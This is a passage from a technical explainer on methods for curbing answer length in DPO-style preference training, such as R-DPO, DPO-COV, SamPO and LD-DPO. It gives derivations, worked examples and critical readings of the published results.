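The sign is easy to get wrong in code. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) prints the loss with a minus sign before the length term and describes a larger gradient for pairs whose chosen answer is longer. That loss corresponds to a negative $\alpha$, which gives a bonus for every token and would encourage the verbosity that R-DPO is meant to prevent.

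Subtracting a term inside the sigmoid raises the margin by which the preferred answer must lead, and adding one lowers it. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) subtracts an amount that grows with the difference between the two answers' quality scores, so a clearly better answer has to lead by more. R-DPO lowers the required margin when the preferred answer is longer, because length helps to explain those wins.

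*Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a more general loss before R-DPO. It was meant to train a model on several rewards at once, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, using preference labels for only one of them. The loss takes the difference in the other reward between the two answers, multiplies it by that reward's relative importance and subtracts the result from the margin. If the other reward is brevity, $-|y|$, the subtraction produces R-DPO's plus sign. With weight $w$ on brevity and $1-w$ on the labelled preference, the penalty coefficient is $w/(1-w)$, so a coefficient of 0.01 gives brevity, counted in tokens, about 1% of the total weight.

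### What one token costs

In the formula for the optimal model, each token lowers an answer's log-probability by $\alpha/\beta$. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.1$, this is 0.1 nats (a nat is one unit of natural logarithm), so each token multiplies the answer's probability by about 0.90. An extra 80 tokens multiply it by $e^{-8}$, or about 1 in 3,000. To offset this, the longer answer needs a reward 0.8 higher.

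The strength of the length penalty therefore depends on both $\alpha$ and $\beta$. An $\alpha$ of 0.01 gives a penalty of 0.2 nats per token at $\beta = 0.05$ and 0.02 nats at $\beta = 0.5$. Developers who lower $\beta$ to let the model learn more from the labels also strengthen the length penalty, unless they lower $\alpha$ in proportion.

The ratio appears in the loss too. Writing $\ell_t$ for a token log-ratio, the expression inside the sigmoid is

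$$m + \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|) = \beta\left[\sum_{t \in y_w}\Big(\ell_t + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}\Big) - \sum_{t \in y_l}\Big(\ell_t + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}\Big)\right]$$

so R-DPO amounts to adding $\alpha/\beta$ to every token log-ratio. In the lower half of the table, mean log-ratios of −0.01 and −0.03 count as +0.09 and +0.07. Each additional token of the chosen answer then enlarges the margin, where in plain DPO it shrank it.

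These discounts describe the exact optimum, and a training run can stop far short of it. Park and colleagues also trained Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, on UltraFeedback with $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.1$. The formula gives a discount of 0.5 nats per token, which would make an answer with ten extra tokens about 150 times less likely. The model's answers on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations, averaged 269 tokens, compared with 276 for plain DPO and 252 before DPO. The penalty therefore removed 29% of the added length. The whole reduction came from the second turn, since first-turn answers grew by 3 tokens. The quality score barely changed (6.50 against 6.48). So $\alpha/\beta$ is useful for comparing settings, but it doesn't predict how long the answers will be.

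### The first tests

In their main experiments, Park and colleagues trained all the weights of Pythia 2.8B on HH and TL;DR for one pass through the data, with $\beta$ at 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5. On HH they set $\alpha$ to 0.005 or 0.01. For TL;DR they report values of 0.2 and 0.5 in one place and 0.02 and 0.05 in another. The smaller values are more plausible, because at 0.5 per token a ten-token difference alone would correspond to a 99% chance of winning.

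GPT-4 compared 256 sampled answers from each model, each at most 512 tokens long, with the answers people had preferred in the dataset, with each pair in random order. On HH it chose the more helpful reply, and on TL;DR it chose the summary that better covered the post's most important points.

At the same $\beta$, the penalty shortened the answers considerably, while the win rate rose slightly on HH and fell slightly on TL;DR. Neither change in win rate was statistically significant. With 256 answers, the 90% confidence interval for a win rate near one half extends about 5 percentage points either way, so the test could have missed a small loss of quality. But GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers, which would count against R-DPO's shorter answers.

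R-DPO's gains over plain DPO are larger when the models being compared write answers of about the same length. Models trained with R-DPO at $\beta = 0.05$ wrote answers about as long as those from plain DPO at $\beta = 0.5$, but their win rate was nearly 20% higher on HH and nearly 15% higher on TL;DR, both significant differences. At $\beta = 0.5$, plain DPO keeps answers short by holding the model close to the reference model, so the model also learns less of whatever else the labels contain. The comparison shows that penalizing length is a better way to keep answers short than raising $\beta$. At the same $\beta$, answers from R-DPO and plain DPO were about equally good.

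Park and colleagues also followed one pair of HH runs at $\beta = 0.1$ through two passes over the data. Plain DPO's win rate peaked within the first tenth of the first pass. The R-DPO run showed little or no growth in length at that stage, and its win rate kept improving throughout training. (The paper gives $\alpha$ as 0.1 for this run, which may be a misprint, since it is ten times the largest value in the other HH experiments.) After two passes, R-DPO had a higher win rate than plain DPO, its answers were little more than half as long, and its KL divergence was less than 40% of plain DPO's.

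They suggest that R-DPO has to learn the harder features of good answers because it no longer gains from length. The results fit this account. R-DPO's final win rate is also convincing in one respect, since it came from shorter answers scored by a judge biased toward long ones. But the comparison is with plain DPO after two passes, when its win rate had already peaked, and a developer can stop training at the peak. R-DPO's smaller KL divergence also complicates the comparison, because a plain DPO run with a lower learning rate would have stayed closer to the reference model too, and it might have kept improving for longer.

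The sample answers in the paper illustrate what the penalty removes. One HH conversation ends with the user asking whether anyone can drive a U-Haul rental truck. The model before DPO replied "No." The DPO model wrote a paragraph that began with driving manuals and digressed to the environmental benefits of less plastic packaging. The R-DPO model wrote two sentences, saying that renters need a driver's licence and at least 2.5 years of driving experience. GPT-4 preferred this last answer to the one in the dataset. It is better focused, but the 2.5-year rule looks invented, and a length penalty doesn't prevent that. Park and colleagues chose samples where R-DPO won and the other two models lost, so these aren't typical.

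Park and colleagues list several limits of their work. They evaluated one model size on two fairly small public datasets, and they don't know how the problem changes with larger models or better data. They tested only DPO, and related methods with other loss functions may behave differently. Their approach also works only for properties that a formula can measure, such as length, and many other ways of exploiting the labels can't be measured this way.

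### Repeated rounds on new data: iterative length-regularized DPO

These runs all used a fixed dataset. In iterative DPO, the model writes new answers after each round of training, a reward model labels them, and the next round trains on the new pairs. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, found that the length problem is worse in this setting.

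The latest model serves as both the starting point and the reference model of each round, which helps to explain why. The KL penalty then limits only how far the model moves within a round. If every round reached its exact optimum, the model after $n$ rounds would be

$$\pi_{n+1}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_1(y\mid x)\, \exp\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(r(x,y) - \alpha_i|y|\big)\right)$$

where $\pi_1$ is the original model and $\alpha_i$ the penalty coefficient in round $i$. Any reward for length accumulates from round to round, and so does the penalty against it. The new pairs also have the lengths that the model currently produces, so the penalty acts on those lengths directly. With a fixed dataset, the model can drift to lengths that no training pair contains.

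Liu, Zhou and colleagues started with OpenChat 3.5, a 7-billion-parameter chat model. In the first round, they trained it on the two best answers to each prompt in Nectar, a public dataset of answers ranked by GPT-4. They applied no length penalty in this round because OpenChat's answers on AlpacaEval 2 averaged only 1,376 characters, while those of most leading models averaged about 2,000. In the second and third rounds, the model wrote two answers to each prompt, a 34-billion-parameter reward model picked the better one, and they trained on these pairs using the R-DPO loss with $\alpha = 0.02$. They released the result as Storm-7B. For comparison, they also ran three rounds without a penalty.

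| Model | Mean length in characters | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat 3.5 | 1,376 | 17.7% | 12.4% |
| After round 1 (no penalty yet) | 2,058 | 29.4% | 30.5% |
| After round 2 | 1,938 | 42.1% | 41.7% |
| After round 3 | 2,045 | 50.5% | 50.3% |
| After round 3, never penalized | about 5,600 | 45.5% | 57.6% |

The win rates are against GPT-4 Preview, a version of GPT-4 from November 2023. With the penalty, answers stayed at their first-round length. Without it, they grew to about four times their original length and, according to Liu, Zhou and colleagues, contained meaningless repetition and overcomplicated reasoning. The unpenalized model has the higher raw win rate, so the evidence for the penalty comes from the length-adjusted win rate and other benchmarks. On MT-Bench, the penalized model scored 7.02 and the unpenalized one 6.41. On Arena-Hard, a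 set of 500 difficult user queries, the penalized model won 20.7% of comparisons and the unpenalized one 18.1%. Plain DPO on the first-round data alone did slightly better than both on Arena-Hard, at 22.1%.

The penalty may have lowered scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. The model scored 73.7 after the first round, 66.4 after the second, which introduced the penalty, and 65.8 after the third. A model that learns to be brief might leave out steps it needs. But the second round was also the first to train on the model's own answers, and Liu, Zhou and colleagues report no GSM8K scores for the unpenalized run, so the cause is unclear. They also point out that length is not the same as verbosity, and suggest replacing the token count with a reward model trained to recognize verbosity.

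The penalty does not always limit length so well in this setting. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) used R-DPO as a baseline and found that it shortened answers from 1,709 to 1,613 on average, a 6% reduction that the paper calls limited. The paper also tried penalizing length earlier, when the reward model labels the answers. This method subtracts $\alpha|y|$ from each answer's score, picks the winner and trains with plain DPO. The minus sign is correct here because the labels already include the penalty.

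If the labels were sampled from the Bradley-Terry model, both methods would have the same optimal model. But a reward model that always picks the higher-scoring answer loses information, because the length penalty changes a label only when it exceeds the difference in scores. In the 2025 tests, the labelling penalty often failed. Its best setting shortened the answers only slightly and made them worse.

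### Adding terms for bad labels and overoptimization: DPO-COV

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO*, combine R-DPO's length penalty with corrections for corruption and overoptimization. Corruption means wrong labels, whether from carelessness or malice. Overoptimization occurs when training raises the estimated reward of answers whose real quality is low. The method is called DPO-COV, after the initials of corruption, overoptimization and verbosity.

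To allow for wrong labels, Chen and colleagues add an unknown amount of noise to each pair's reward difference in the Bradley-Terry model. The loss estimates this noise and charges a price $\lambda$ for it, so that most pairs receive none. Write $u = m + \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)$ for the R-DPO expression and $s$ for the size of the estimated noise. The loss for one pair is then

$$-\log\sigma(u + s) + \lambda s - \beta\eta\,\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x), \qquad s = \max\Big(0,\ \log\big(\tfrac{1}{\lambda} - 1\big) - u\Big)$$

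for $\lambda$ below 1, and $s = 0$ otherwise. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\eta = 0$ this is R-DPO, and setting $\alpha$ to zero as well gives DPO.

Where $s$ is positive, $u + s$ equals $\log(1/\lambda - 1)$, and the gradient weight is exactly $\lambda$. Otherwise the weight is the same as in R-DPO. The noise term therefore caps the weight at $\lambda$, so a pair that the model firmly ranks opposite to its label, perhaps because the label is wrong, can't dominate the update. The cap can also work against the length penalty. In the running example with positive log-ratios and $\alpha = 0.02$, R-DPO gives the pair whose shorter answer won a weight of 0.81, which a cap of $\lambda = 0.7$ reduces to 0.7.

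The term with $\eta$ adds a small amount of ordinary supervised training on the chosen answer. It keeps probability on answers in the dataset, a safeguard that plain DPO lacks.

Chen and colleagues prove that their loss has the same solutions as a corresponding RLHF problem with an explicit reward. They also bound how far the trained model $\hat\pi$ can fall short of the best possible one. They measure a model by $J(\pi)$, its expected true reward minus $\alpha$ times its expected length minus $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the reference model. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

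$$\max_\pi J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{(G^2+1)(3+e^R)}{\sqrt{N}}\sqrt{C + 5\log\frac{K}{\delta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs, $R$ is the upper limit on rewards, and $C$ is the total size of the true label noise. $G$ gets smaller as the data better cover the answers a good model would give, and $K$ is the number of reward functions needed to approximate every candidate to within $1/N$. The proof assumes that the true reward is among the candidates and that $G$ is finite. If $C$ grows no faster than $\log N$, the gap shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$, which matches the best known results for clean data without a length penalty.

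The guarantee provides weaker support for the method than it appears to. The theorem requires $\lambda$ to be at least $\sigma(R)$. It considers only models whose rewards lie between 0 and $R$, so $u$ is never below $-R$ and the gradient weight never exceeds $\sigma(R)$. The cap therefore never takes effect, and $s$ is always zero. The bound holds for data with some wrong labels, but for a loss whose noise correction is switched off. If a fixed fraction of labels is wrong, $C$ grows in proportion to $N$ and the bound stops shrinking, so the guarantee does not cover such data. Because $J$ already contains the developer's $\alpha$, the theorem does not show whether that value is sensible or how much shorter the answers become.

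In the experiments, Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model on about 7,000 pairs, with $\beta = 0.05$. They repeated the test after flipping a quarter of the labels, and again with three rounds of newly generated answers. In that last version the $\eta$ term has the opposite sign, to encourage the model to try answers unlike the reference model's. The win rates are length-controlled rates against GPT-4 Preview:

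| Training | Win rate, original labels | Mean length, original labels | Win rate, 25% of labels flipped | Win rate, new answers each round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 4.92% | 747 | 4.92% | 4.92% |
| DPO | 6.29% | 709 | 6.03% | 6.58% |
| Length cost only (R-DPO) | 7.30% | 706 | 6.38% | 6.19% |
| Noise term only | 7.04% | 671 | 6.80% | 7.03% |
| Overoptimization term only | 5.50% | 711 | 5.92% | 6.23% |
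| All three (DPO-COV) | 7.61% | 700 | 6.50% | 7.87% |

DPO-COV has the highest win rate in two of the three settings, but the noise term alone does better when a quarter of the labels are wrong. The test has only 805 instructions. If each verdict is a plain win or loss, the standard error of a rate near 6% is almost 0.9 percentage points, so most of the gaps between methods could be due to chance.

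The experiment also could not test whether the length penalty corrects verbosity, because plain DPO made the answers shorter than the reference model's (709 against 747). Chen and colleagues chose $\alpha = 0.0005$ by a search on held-out data, a penalty so small that an 80-token difference changes a pair's starting weight only from 0.50 to 0.49. Answers became 3 units shorter on average. Such a slight change to the loss is unlikely to have raised the win rate by a full point, and when each round used new answers, the length penalty alone scored below plain DPO.

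## Sampling equally many tokens from both answers: SamPO

R-DPO keeps every token log-ratio and adds a length penalty to the margin. SamPO, the method of Lu and colleagues, instead leaves out some of the longer answer's log-ratios so that both answers contribute the same number of terms. It adds no penalty to the margin and therefore has no penalty coefficient.

### The algorithm

A training step with SamPO handles each preference pair as follows:

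1. Run the trained model and the reference model on both complete answers and compute every token log-ratio $\ell_t$.
2. Set $T = \min(|y_w|, |y_l|)$, the length of the shorter answer.
3. Draw $T$ token positions uniformly at random from each answer. Call the two sets of positions $S_w$ and $S_l$.
4. Add up the log-ratios at those positions and put the difference into the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SamPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(m_S)\big], \qquad m_S = \beta\Big[\sum_{t \in S_w} \ell_t - \sum_{t \in S_l} \ell_t\Big]$$

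Both models read the full text, so a token outside the sample still serves as context for the tokens after it.

The formula in Lu and colleagues' paper doesn't specify whether a draw can include the same position twice. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), which tests SamPO on factual training data, describes drawing without replacement. The $T$ positions drawn from the shorter answer are then all of its tokens, and only the longer answer loses any. Lu and colleagues' paper also doesn't specify whether a pair gets a new sample each time training returns to it. The calculations below assume draws without replacement and a new sample at every step.

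### The mean and variance of a sampled sum

Take an answer with $n$ tokens and a mean log-ratio of $\bar\ell$. Each token has a chance of $T/n$ of entering the sample, so the expected sum is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \in S} \ell_t\Big] = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{T}{n}\,\ell_t = T\,\bar\ell$$

and the expected margin is

$$\mathbb{E}[m_S] = \beta\, T\,(\bar\ell_w - \bar\ell_l)$$

On average, SamPO multiplies the difference between the two answers' mean log-ratios by the length of the shorter answer. This is length normalization on a different scale, with noise from the sampling.

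In the running example, the answers have 200 and 120 tokens, $\beta$ is 0.1, and the chosen answer's mean log-ratio is 0.02 above the rejected answer's. The expected margin is 0.1 × 120 × 0.02 = 0.24, whichever answer is longer and whatever the sign of the log-ratios:

| Mean log-ratio per token (chosen, rejected) | DPO margin, chosen answer longer | DPO margin, chosen answer shorter | Expected SamPO margin, either way |
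|---|---|---|---|
| +0.03, +0.01 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| +0.01, −0.01 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| −0.01, −0.03 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.24 |

At a margin of 0.24, the gradient weight is 0.44 in every case. On average, SamPO removes the overestimated and underestimated rewards that Lu and colleagues describe, along with the difference in gradient weight they caused. The expected margin still depends on the lengths of the answers in a pair. A pair with answers of 400 and 240 tokens and the same mean log-ratios as in these cases would have an expected margin of 0.48.

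The noise depends on how much the log-ratios vary within the longer answer. Let $s^2$ be their variance, and let $I_t$ be 1 if token $t$ enters the sample and 0 if it doesn't. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(I_t) = \frac{T}{n}\Big(1-\frac{T}{n}\Big), \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(I_t, I_u) = -\frac{1}{n-1}\,\frac{T}{n}\Big(1-\frac{T}{n}\Big)$$

The covariance is negative because each token in the sample leaves one place fewer for the others. The deviations $\ell_t - \bar\ell$ sum to zero, so the sum of the products of different deviations is $-ns^2$. Putting these together gives

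$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_{t \in S}\ell_t\Big) = \frac{T}{n}\Big(1-\frac{T}{n}\Big)\Big[ns^2 + \frac{ns^2}{n-1}\Big] = T s^2\,\frac{n-T}{n-1}$$

The variance is zero for the shorter answer, where $n = T$, and about $48s^2$ for the 200-token answer, so the margin has a standard deviation of about $0.7s$. If the log-ratios within the longer answer have a standard deviation of $s = 0.3$, the margin's standard deviation is 0.21, almost as large as its expected value of 0.24. The gradient weight then varies between roughly 0.39 and 0.49. Drawing with replacement would make both sums random and more than double the noise.

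A token outside the sample contributes nothing to the gradient in that step. In the example, the first step raises the log-probabilities of 120 tokens and lowers those of 120 others, each with a coefficient of 0.05. Each token of the longer answer is sampled 60% of the time, so its coefficient averages 0.03 over many draws. In a run of three passes through the data, about 6% of the longer answer's tokens would never be sampled.

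### Length normalization, DPO-SANorm and SimPO

A developer who wants to compare mean log-ratios can compute them directly. Length-normalized DPO divides each answer's sum by its own length, which gives the margin

$$m = \beta\,(\bar\ell_w - \bar\ell_l)$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, this margin is only 0.002 in the example, so the gradient weight would stay close to 0.5. Length-normalized DPO therefore needs a much larger $\beta$. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that its $\beta$ scales a per-token quantity, whereas the $\beta$ in ordinary DPO scales a per-answer quantity. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a language model, uses length-normalized DPO with $\beta = 5$, which would make the margin in the example 0.1. Matching SamPO's 0.24 would require $\beta = 12$.

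Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2025), in *RainbowPO*, tested length normalization on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model wrote five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, a reward model scored them, and the best and worst formed the preference pair. Compared with plain DPO, length normalization cut the average length on AlpacaEval 2 from 2,169 to 1,942 and raised the length-controlled win rate from 41.9% to 44.3%. The raw win rate stayed at about 42%. Removing length normalization from their full method, which makes several other changes to DPO, increased the average length from 1,878 to 2,108 and lowered the length-controlled win rate from 51.7% to 45.7%, a larger loss than from removing either of the other two components they tested.

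Other work has found length normalization harmful. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) introduces a loss that weights tokens by attention and multiplies each answer's weighted average by the answer's length. Removing the multiplication significantly lowered scores on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. The paper argues that a model trained without it maximizes the average reward per token at the expense of the total. It also notes that removing the multiplication effectively lowers $\beta$, so the lower scores could come from the change of scale as well as from the averaging.

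Zhao and colleagues describe length normalization as equivalent to a length penalty with a suitable coefficient. This is true for choosing a single best answer, because if $\alpha$ is the highest value of $r/|y|$ among all answers, the answer that reaches it also maximizes $r - \alpha|y|$. But the two training losses are not equivalent, since at the first step length-normalized DPO weights all pairs equally, while R-DPO gives more weight to pairs whose shorter answer won.

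Lu and colleagues considered averaging too, and scaled it back up to the size of an ordinary DPO margin. Their averaged variant, DPO-SANorm, multiplies the difference in means by the average length of the two answers:

$$m = \beta\,\frac{|y_w|+|y_l|}{2}\,(\bar\ell_w - \bar\ell_l)$$

In the example this is 0.1 × 160 × 0.02 = 0.32, a third more than SamPO's expected margin. The more unequal the lengths, the larger the difference in scale. For answers of 300 and 100 tokens, the DPO-SANorm margin is twice as large. (The method that Lu and colleagues' tables list as "Length-normed DPO" is R-DPO, which does no averaging.)

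SimPO, which has no reference model, averages log-probabilities instead:

$$m_{\text{SimPO}} = \beta\left[\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{|y_l|}\right] - \gamma$$

The constant $\gamma$ in SimPO is the margin by which the chosen answer's score should exceed the rejected one's. Suppose the chosen answer has rarer words, with a mean log-probability of −1.2 per token against −1.0 for the rejected one, and both figures are the same under the trained and reference models. The margin is then zero in length-normalized DPO, DPO-SANorm and SamPO, because each answer's log-ratios are zero on average. In SimPO with $\beta = 2.5$, the value Lu and colleagues used, it is −0.5 before subtracting $\gamma$. SimPO therefore puts extra weight on pairs whose chosen answer was less predictable before training.

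Zhao and colleagues show that SimPO has the same form as length-normalized DPO with an imaginary reference model. In every pair, this model's mean log-probability is higher for the chosen answer than for the rejected one by the same fixed amount. In their tests, a mixture of the imaginary model and the real reference model did better than either alone.

### Whether sampling has an advantage over averaging

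Lu and colleagues chose sampling over averaging, arguing that averaging removes the variation among tokens. The algebra offers little support for this argument. A mean doesn't record how the log-ratios vary within an answer, but neither does the full sum in plain DPO, which is the mean times the number of tokens. In a sampled sum, the variation appears as random noise, which carries no information about which tokens made the answer better. Averaging also leaves each token with its own term in the gradient.

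Sampling does have one systematic effect. The loss is a convex function of the margin, so noise raises its expected value:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\sigma(m_S)\big] \approx -\log\sigma(\bar m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma(\bar m)\,\sigma(-\bar m)\,\mathrm{Var}(m_S)$$

where $\bar m$ is the expected margin. Training can lower the added term by making the log-ratios in the longer answer more alike. If anything, sampling discourages the variation that it was meant to preserve, although the effect is small. With a standard deviation of 0.3 within the answer, the extra term in the example is 0.005, on top of a loss of 0.58.

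The experimental case for sampling comes from an ablation with Tulu 2 on UltraFeedback. Lu and colleagues compared SamPO with DPO-SANorm and with top-K sampling, which takes the $T$ largest log-ratios from each answer in place of a random $T$:

| Method | Average of five benchmarks | Raw win rate, AlpacaEval 2 | Length-controlled win rate | Mean length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 52.80 | 10.66% | 15.02% | 372 |
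| SamPO | 52.99 | 11.77% | 17.60% | 339 |
| DPO-SANorm | 52.40 | 9.21% | 14.53% | 283 |
| Top-K sampling | 52.25 | 10.65% | 14.34% | 341 |

Lu and colleagues conclude that sampling works better than averaging, and SamPO has the higher win rates. But DPO-SANorm removed 81% of the added length and SamPO only 30%, so averaging was the better method in this test for someone who mainly wants shorter answers.

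The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of sampling. DPO-SANorm has a larger multiplier on the difference in means, which acts like a larger $\beta$ and should keep the model closer to the reference. That alone could produce shorter answers and a lower win rate. A cleaner control would multiply the averages by the shorter length $T$, which gives the same expected margin as SamPO without the sampling noise. Lu and colleagues don't report this control.

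The quality gaps are also small given that they come from single runs. Almost all of SamPO's lead over DPO-SANorm on the five benchmarks comes from TruthfulQA (41.37 against 38.43). With 817 questions, one TruthfulQA score has a standard error of about 1.7 points. On AlpacaEval 2, a win rate near 15% has a standard error of about 1.3 points if each verdict is a plain win or loss.

*Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) tests this more directly by adding SamPO's sampling to SimPO, which already averages over tokens. If random samples preserved something useful that averages lose, SimPO should improve. With Mistral-7B, SimPO's length-controlled win rate went from 20.0% to 19.6%, its raw win rate from 18.0% to 17.6%, and its average length from 1,777 to 1,789. Adding the same sampling to plain DPO shortened the answers and raised the length-controlled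 win rate from 12.9% to 22.4%. This is what we would expect if SamPO's benefit comes from using the same number of terms for both answers and the randomness contributes nothing.

Top-K sampling probably performs poorly because it raises the longer answer's score. The shorter answer keeps all its tokens, while the longer one keeps only those with the highest log-ratios. If the log-ratios in the 200-token answer follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, the top 120 have a mean 0.064 above the answer's overall mean. This adds 0.1 × 120 × 0.064 = 0.77 to the longer answer's implicit reward. Random sampling gives an average margin of 0.24 whichever answer is longer, but top-K sampling gives 1.01 when the longer answer is the chosen one and −0.53 when it is the rejected one. Equal token counts therefore don't remove the dependence on length unless the selection ignores the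 size of the log-ratios.

Lu and colleagues checked how much the random draws matter by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct with three random seeds. They used Iterative SamPO, a version that also updates the reference model during training:

| Random seed | Average of five benchmarks | Length-controlled win rate | Mean length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 65.55 | 35.14% | 377 |
| 123 | 65.77 | 34.41% | 372 |
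| 2024 | 65.57 | 34.01% | 378 |

The results are stable, with a range of 1.1 percentage points in win rate and 6 tokens in length. But plain DPO barely lengthened this model's answers, so the test provides little evidence about stability where DPO adds a lot of length. The paper gives no such figures for Tulu 2, the model in the ablation.

The evidence that SamPO improves on plain DPO is stronger than the evidence that sampling beats averaging. Lu and colleagues also trained a model based on Qwen1.5-72B on about 480,000 preference samples and had a team of 30 annotators mark its answers as acceptable or incorrect. The share of acceptable answers was 78.2% with SamPO, 72.0% with DPO and 70.0% before either kind of training. On logical reasoning, it was 83.6% with SamPO and 73.3% with DPO. Each category had at least 500 questions, so that gap is too large to be due to chance in which questions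 were chosen. They don't report how long the answers were, so we can't tell whether SamPO also made them shorter.

### The labels can still teach a preference for length

SamPO equalizes the number of terms from the two answers but does not penalize length. If longer answers are usually preferred in the training data, the model can still learn to write them, partly because of the end marker.

A toy model shows the effect. Suppose that the model ends its answer with the same probability $p$ at every token, so that its answers average $1/p$ tokens. An answer of $n$ tokens, including the end marker, consists of $n-1$ decisions to continue and one to stop. Leaving aside the choice of words, its log-probability is $(n-1)\log(1-p) + \log p$. The derivative of this with respect to the log-odds of stopping, $a = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, is $1 - np$. For the pair in which the 200-token answer beat the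 120-token one, the margins respond to $a$ as follows:

$$\text{DPO:}\quad \frac{\partial m}{\partial a} = \beta\big[(1-200p) - (1-120p)\big] = -80\,\beta p$$

$$\text{SamPO, on average:}\quad \frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[m_S]}{\partial a} = \beta\Big[\tfrac{120}{200}(1-200p) - (1-120p)\Big] = -0.4\,\beta$$

Both are negative, so both losses train the model to stop less often. In plain DPO, the terms for the two end markers cancel, leaving those for the longer answer's 80 extra decisions to continue. SamPO cancels those extra terms on average, but it samples the longer answer's end marker only 60% of the time and the shorter answer's every time. Training therefore discourages stopping in the rejected answer more than it encourages stopping in the chosen one. Length-normalized DPO has the same imbalance because it divides the longer answer's end-marker term by 200 and the shorter answer's by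 120.

The two effects are equally strong when the model's answers average 200 tokens. Beyond that length, DPO's effect weakens because $p$ gets smaller, while SamPO's stays the same, so SamPO can make answers longer than DPO does. If the shorter answer is labeled the winner, both effects reverse and make answers shorter.

When a real model stops depends on what it has written so far, so the toy model can't predict actual lengths. But it does show that SamPO can work as designed and still produce longer answers than DPO, as it did on MultiPref in *BA-DPO*. *BA-DPO* also reports how strongly each model favoured the longer answer in held-out pairs. SamPO reduced this preference from 0.13 to 0.09 in the smaller model and from 0.09 to 0.06 in the larger one, so it weakened the length bias in how the models scored existing answers even though the answers they wrote got longer.

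*Style-Debiased DPO* reports the opposite extreme, a SamPO model that wrote only "Answer: X." with no reasons after training on pairs that included long rejected answers. The paper suggests, without testing it, that sampling stops training from pushing down a long rejected answer in proportion to its length, leaving only the push toward the chosen one. That overstates the change, because SamPO still lowers as many token probabilities in the rejected answer as it raises in the chosen one. The end markers may explain more of the result. If a 10-token answer beats a 100-token one, the short answer's end marker is in every sample and the long answer's is in only a tenth of them, so training mostly teaches the model to stop early. Tracking the end marker's probability during training would test this explanation.

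## Giving less weight to the end of the longer answer: LD-DPO

SamPO leaves out a random part of the longer answer. LD-DPO ("LD" stands for "length desensitization") keeps every token of that answer but gives less weight to those at the end. Liu and colleagues justify their method with their argument about the low probability of long texts. That argument fails under the chain rule, but the method may still work for another reason.

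### The modified likelihood

Let $T$ again be the length of the shorter answer, which is the pair's shared length. LD-DPO leaves the first $T$ tokens of each answer alone and raises the probability of every excess token to the power $\alpha$, the tail weight, which lies between 0 and 1:

$$\hat\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\ \prod_{t=T+1}^{|y|} \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})^{\alpha}$$

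LD-DPO multiplies the log-probabilities of the excess tokens by $\alpha$. The shorter answer has no excess tokens, so its likelihood stays the same. The method is plain DPO when $\alpha = 1$, and when $\alpha = 0$ it ignores the excess tokens, which has the same effect as cutting the longer answer at the shared length.

Liu and colleagues describe this as removing verbosity. They factor the probability $p$ of an excess token into $p^{\alpha}$, which they attribute to other preferences, and $p^{1-\alpha}$, which they attribute to a preference for verbosity, and they discard the second factor. But the split is the same for every excess token, so a repeated caveat and a necessary fact lose the same share of their log-probability.

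### Does the tail weight apply to the reference model?

The DPO loss also needs a likelihood from the reference model. Liu and colleagues never write out the complete loss, and all their formulas, including the derivation in the appendix, modify only $\pi_\theta$. TRL, Hugging Face's open-source library for training language models, offers the method through the `ld_alpha` option. The *Paper Index* in its documentation gives the same formula for $\log\pi_\theta$ and doesn't mention the reference model either.

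As written, these formulas apply the tail weight to the trained model alone. But Liu and colleagues also write that only the shared-length part counts at $\alpha = 0$, which is true of the loss only if the reference model's tail drops out too. Whether the weight also applies to the reference model makes a large difference.

Suppose that the tail weight applies to both models. Each excess token's log-ratio then counts $\alpha$ times, and the margin is a weighted average:

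$$m_{\text{both}} = \alpha\, m + (1-\alpha)\, m_T$$

Here $m$ is the DPO margin and $m_T$ is the margin after cutting the longer answer at the shared length. For the pair with answers of 200 and 120 tokens and $\beta = 0.1$:

| Mean log-ratio per token (chosen, rejected) | Chosen answer | DPO (α = 1) | α = 0.5 | α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.03, +0.01 | longer | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| +0.03, +0.01 | shorter | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
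| −0.01, −0.03 | longer | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| −0.01, −0.03 | shorter | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

At $\alpha = 0$ the margin equals SamPO's expected margin, without the sampling noise. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the correction is mild, with gradient weights of 0.41 and 0.45, compared with 0.38 and 0.46 in plain DPO.

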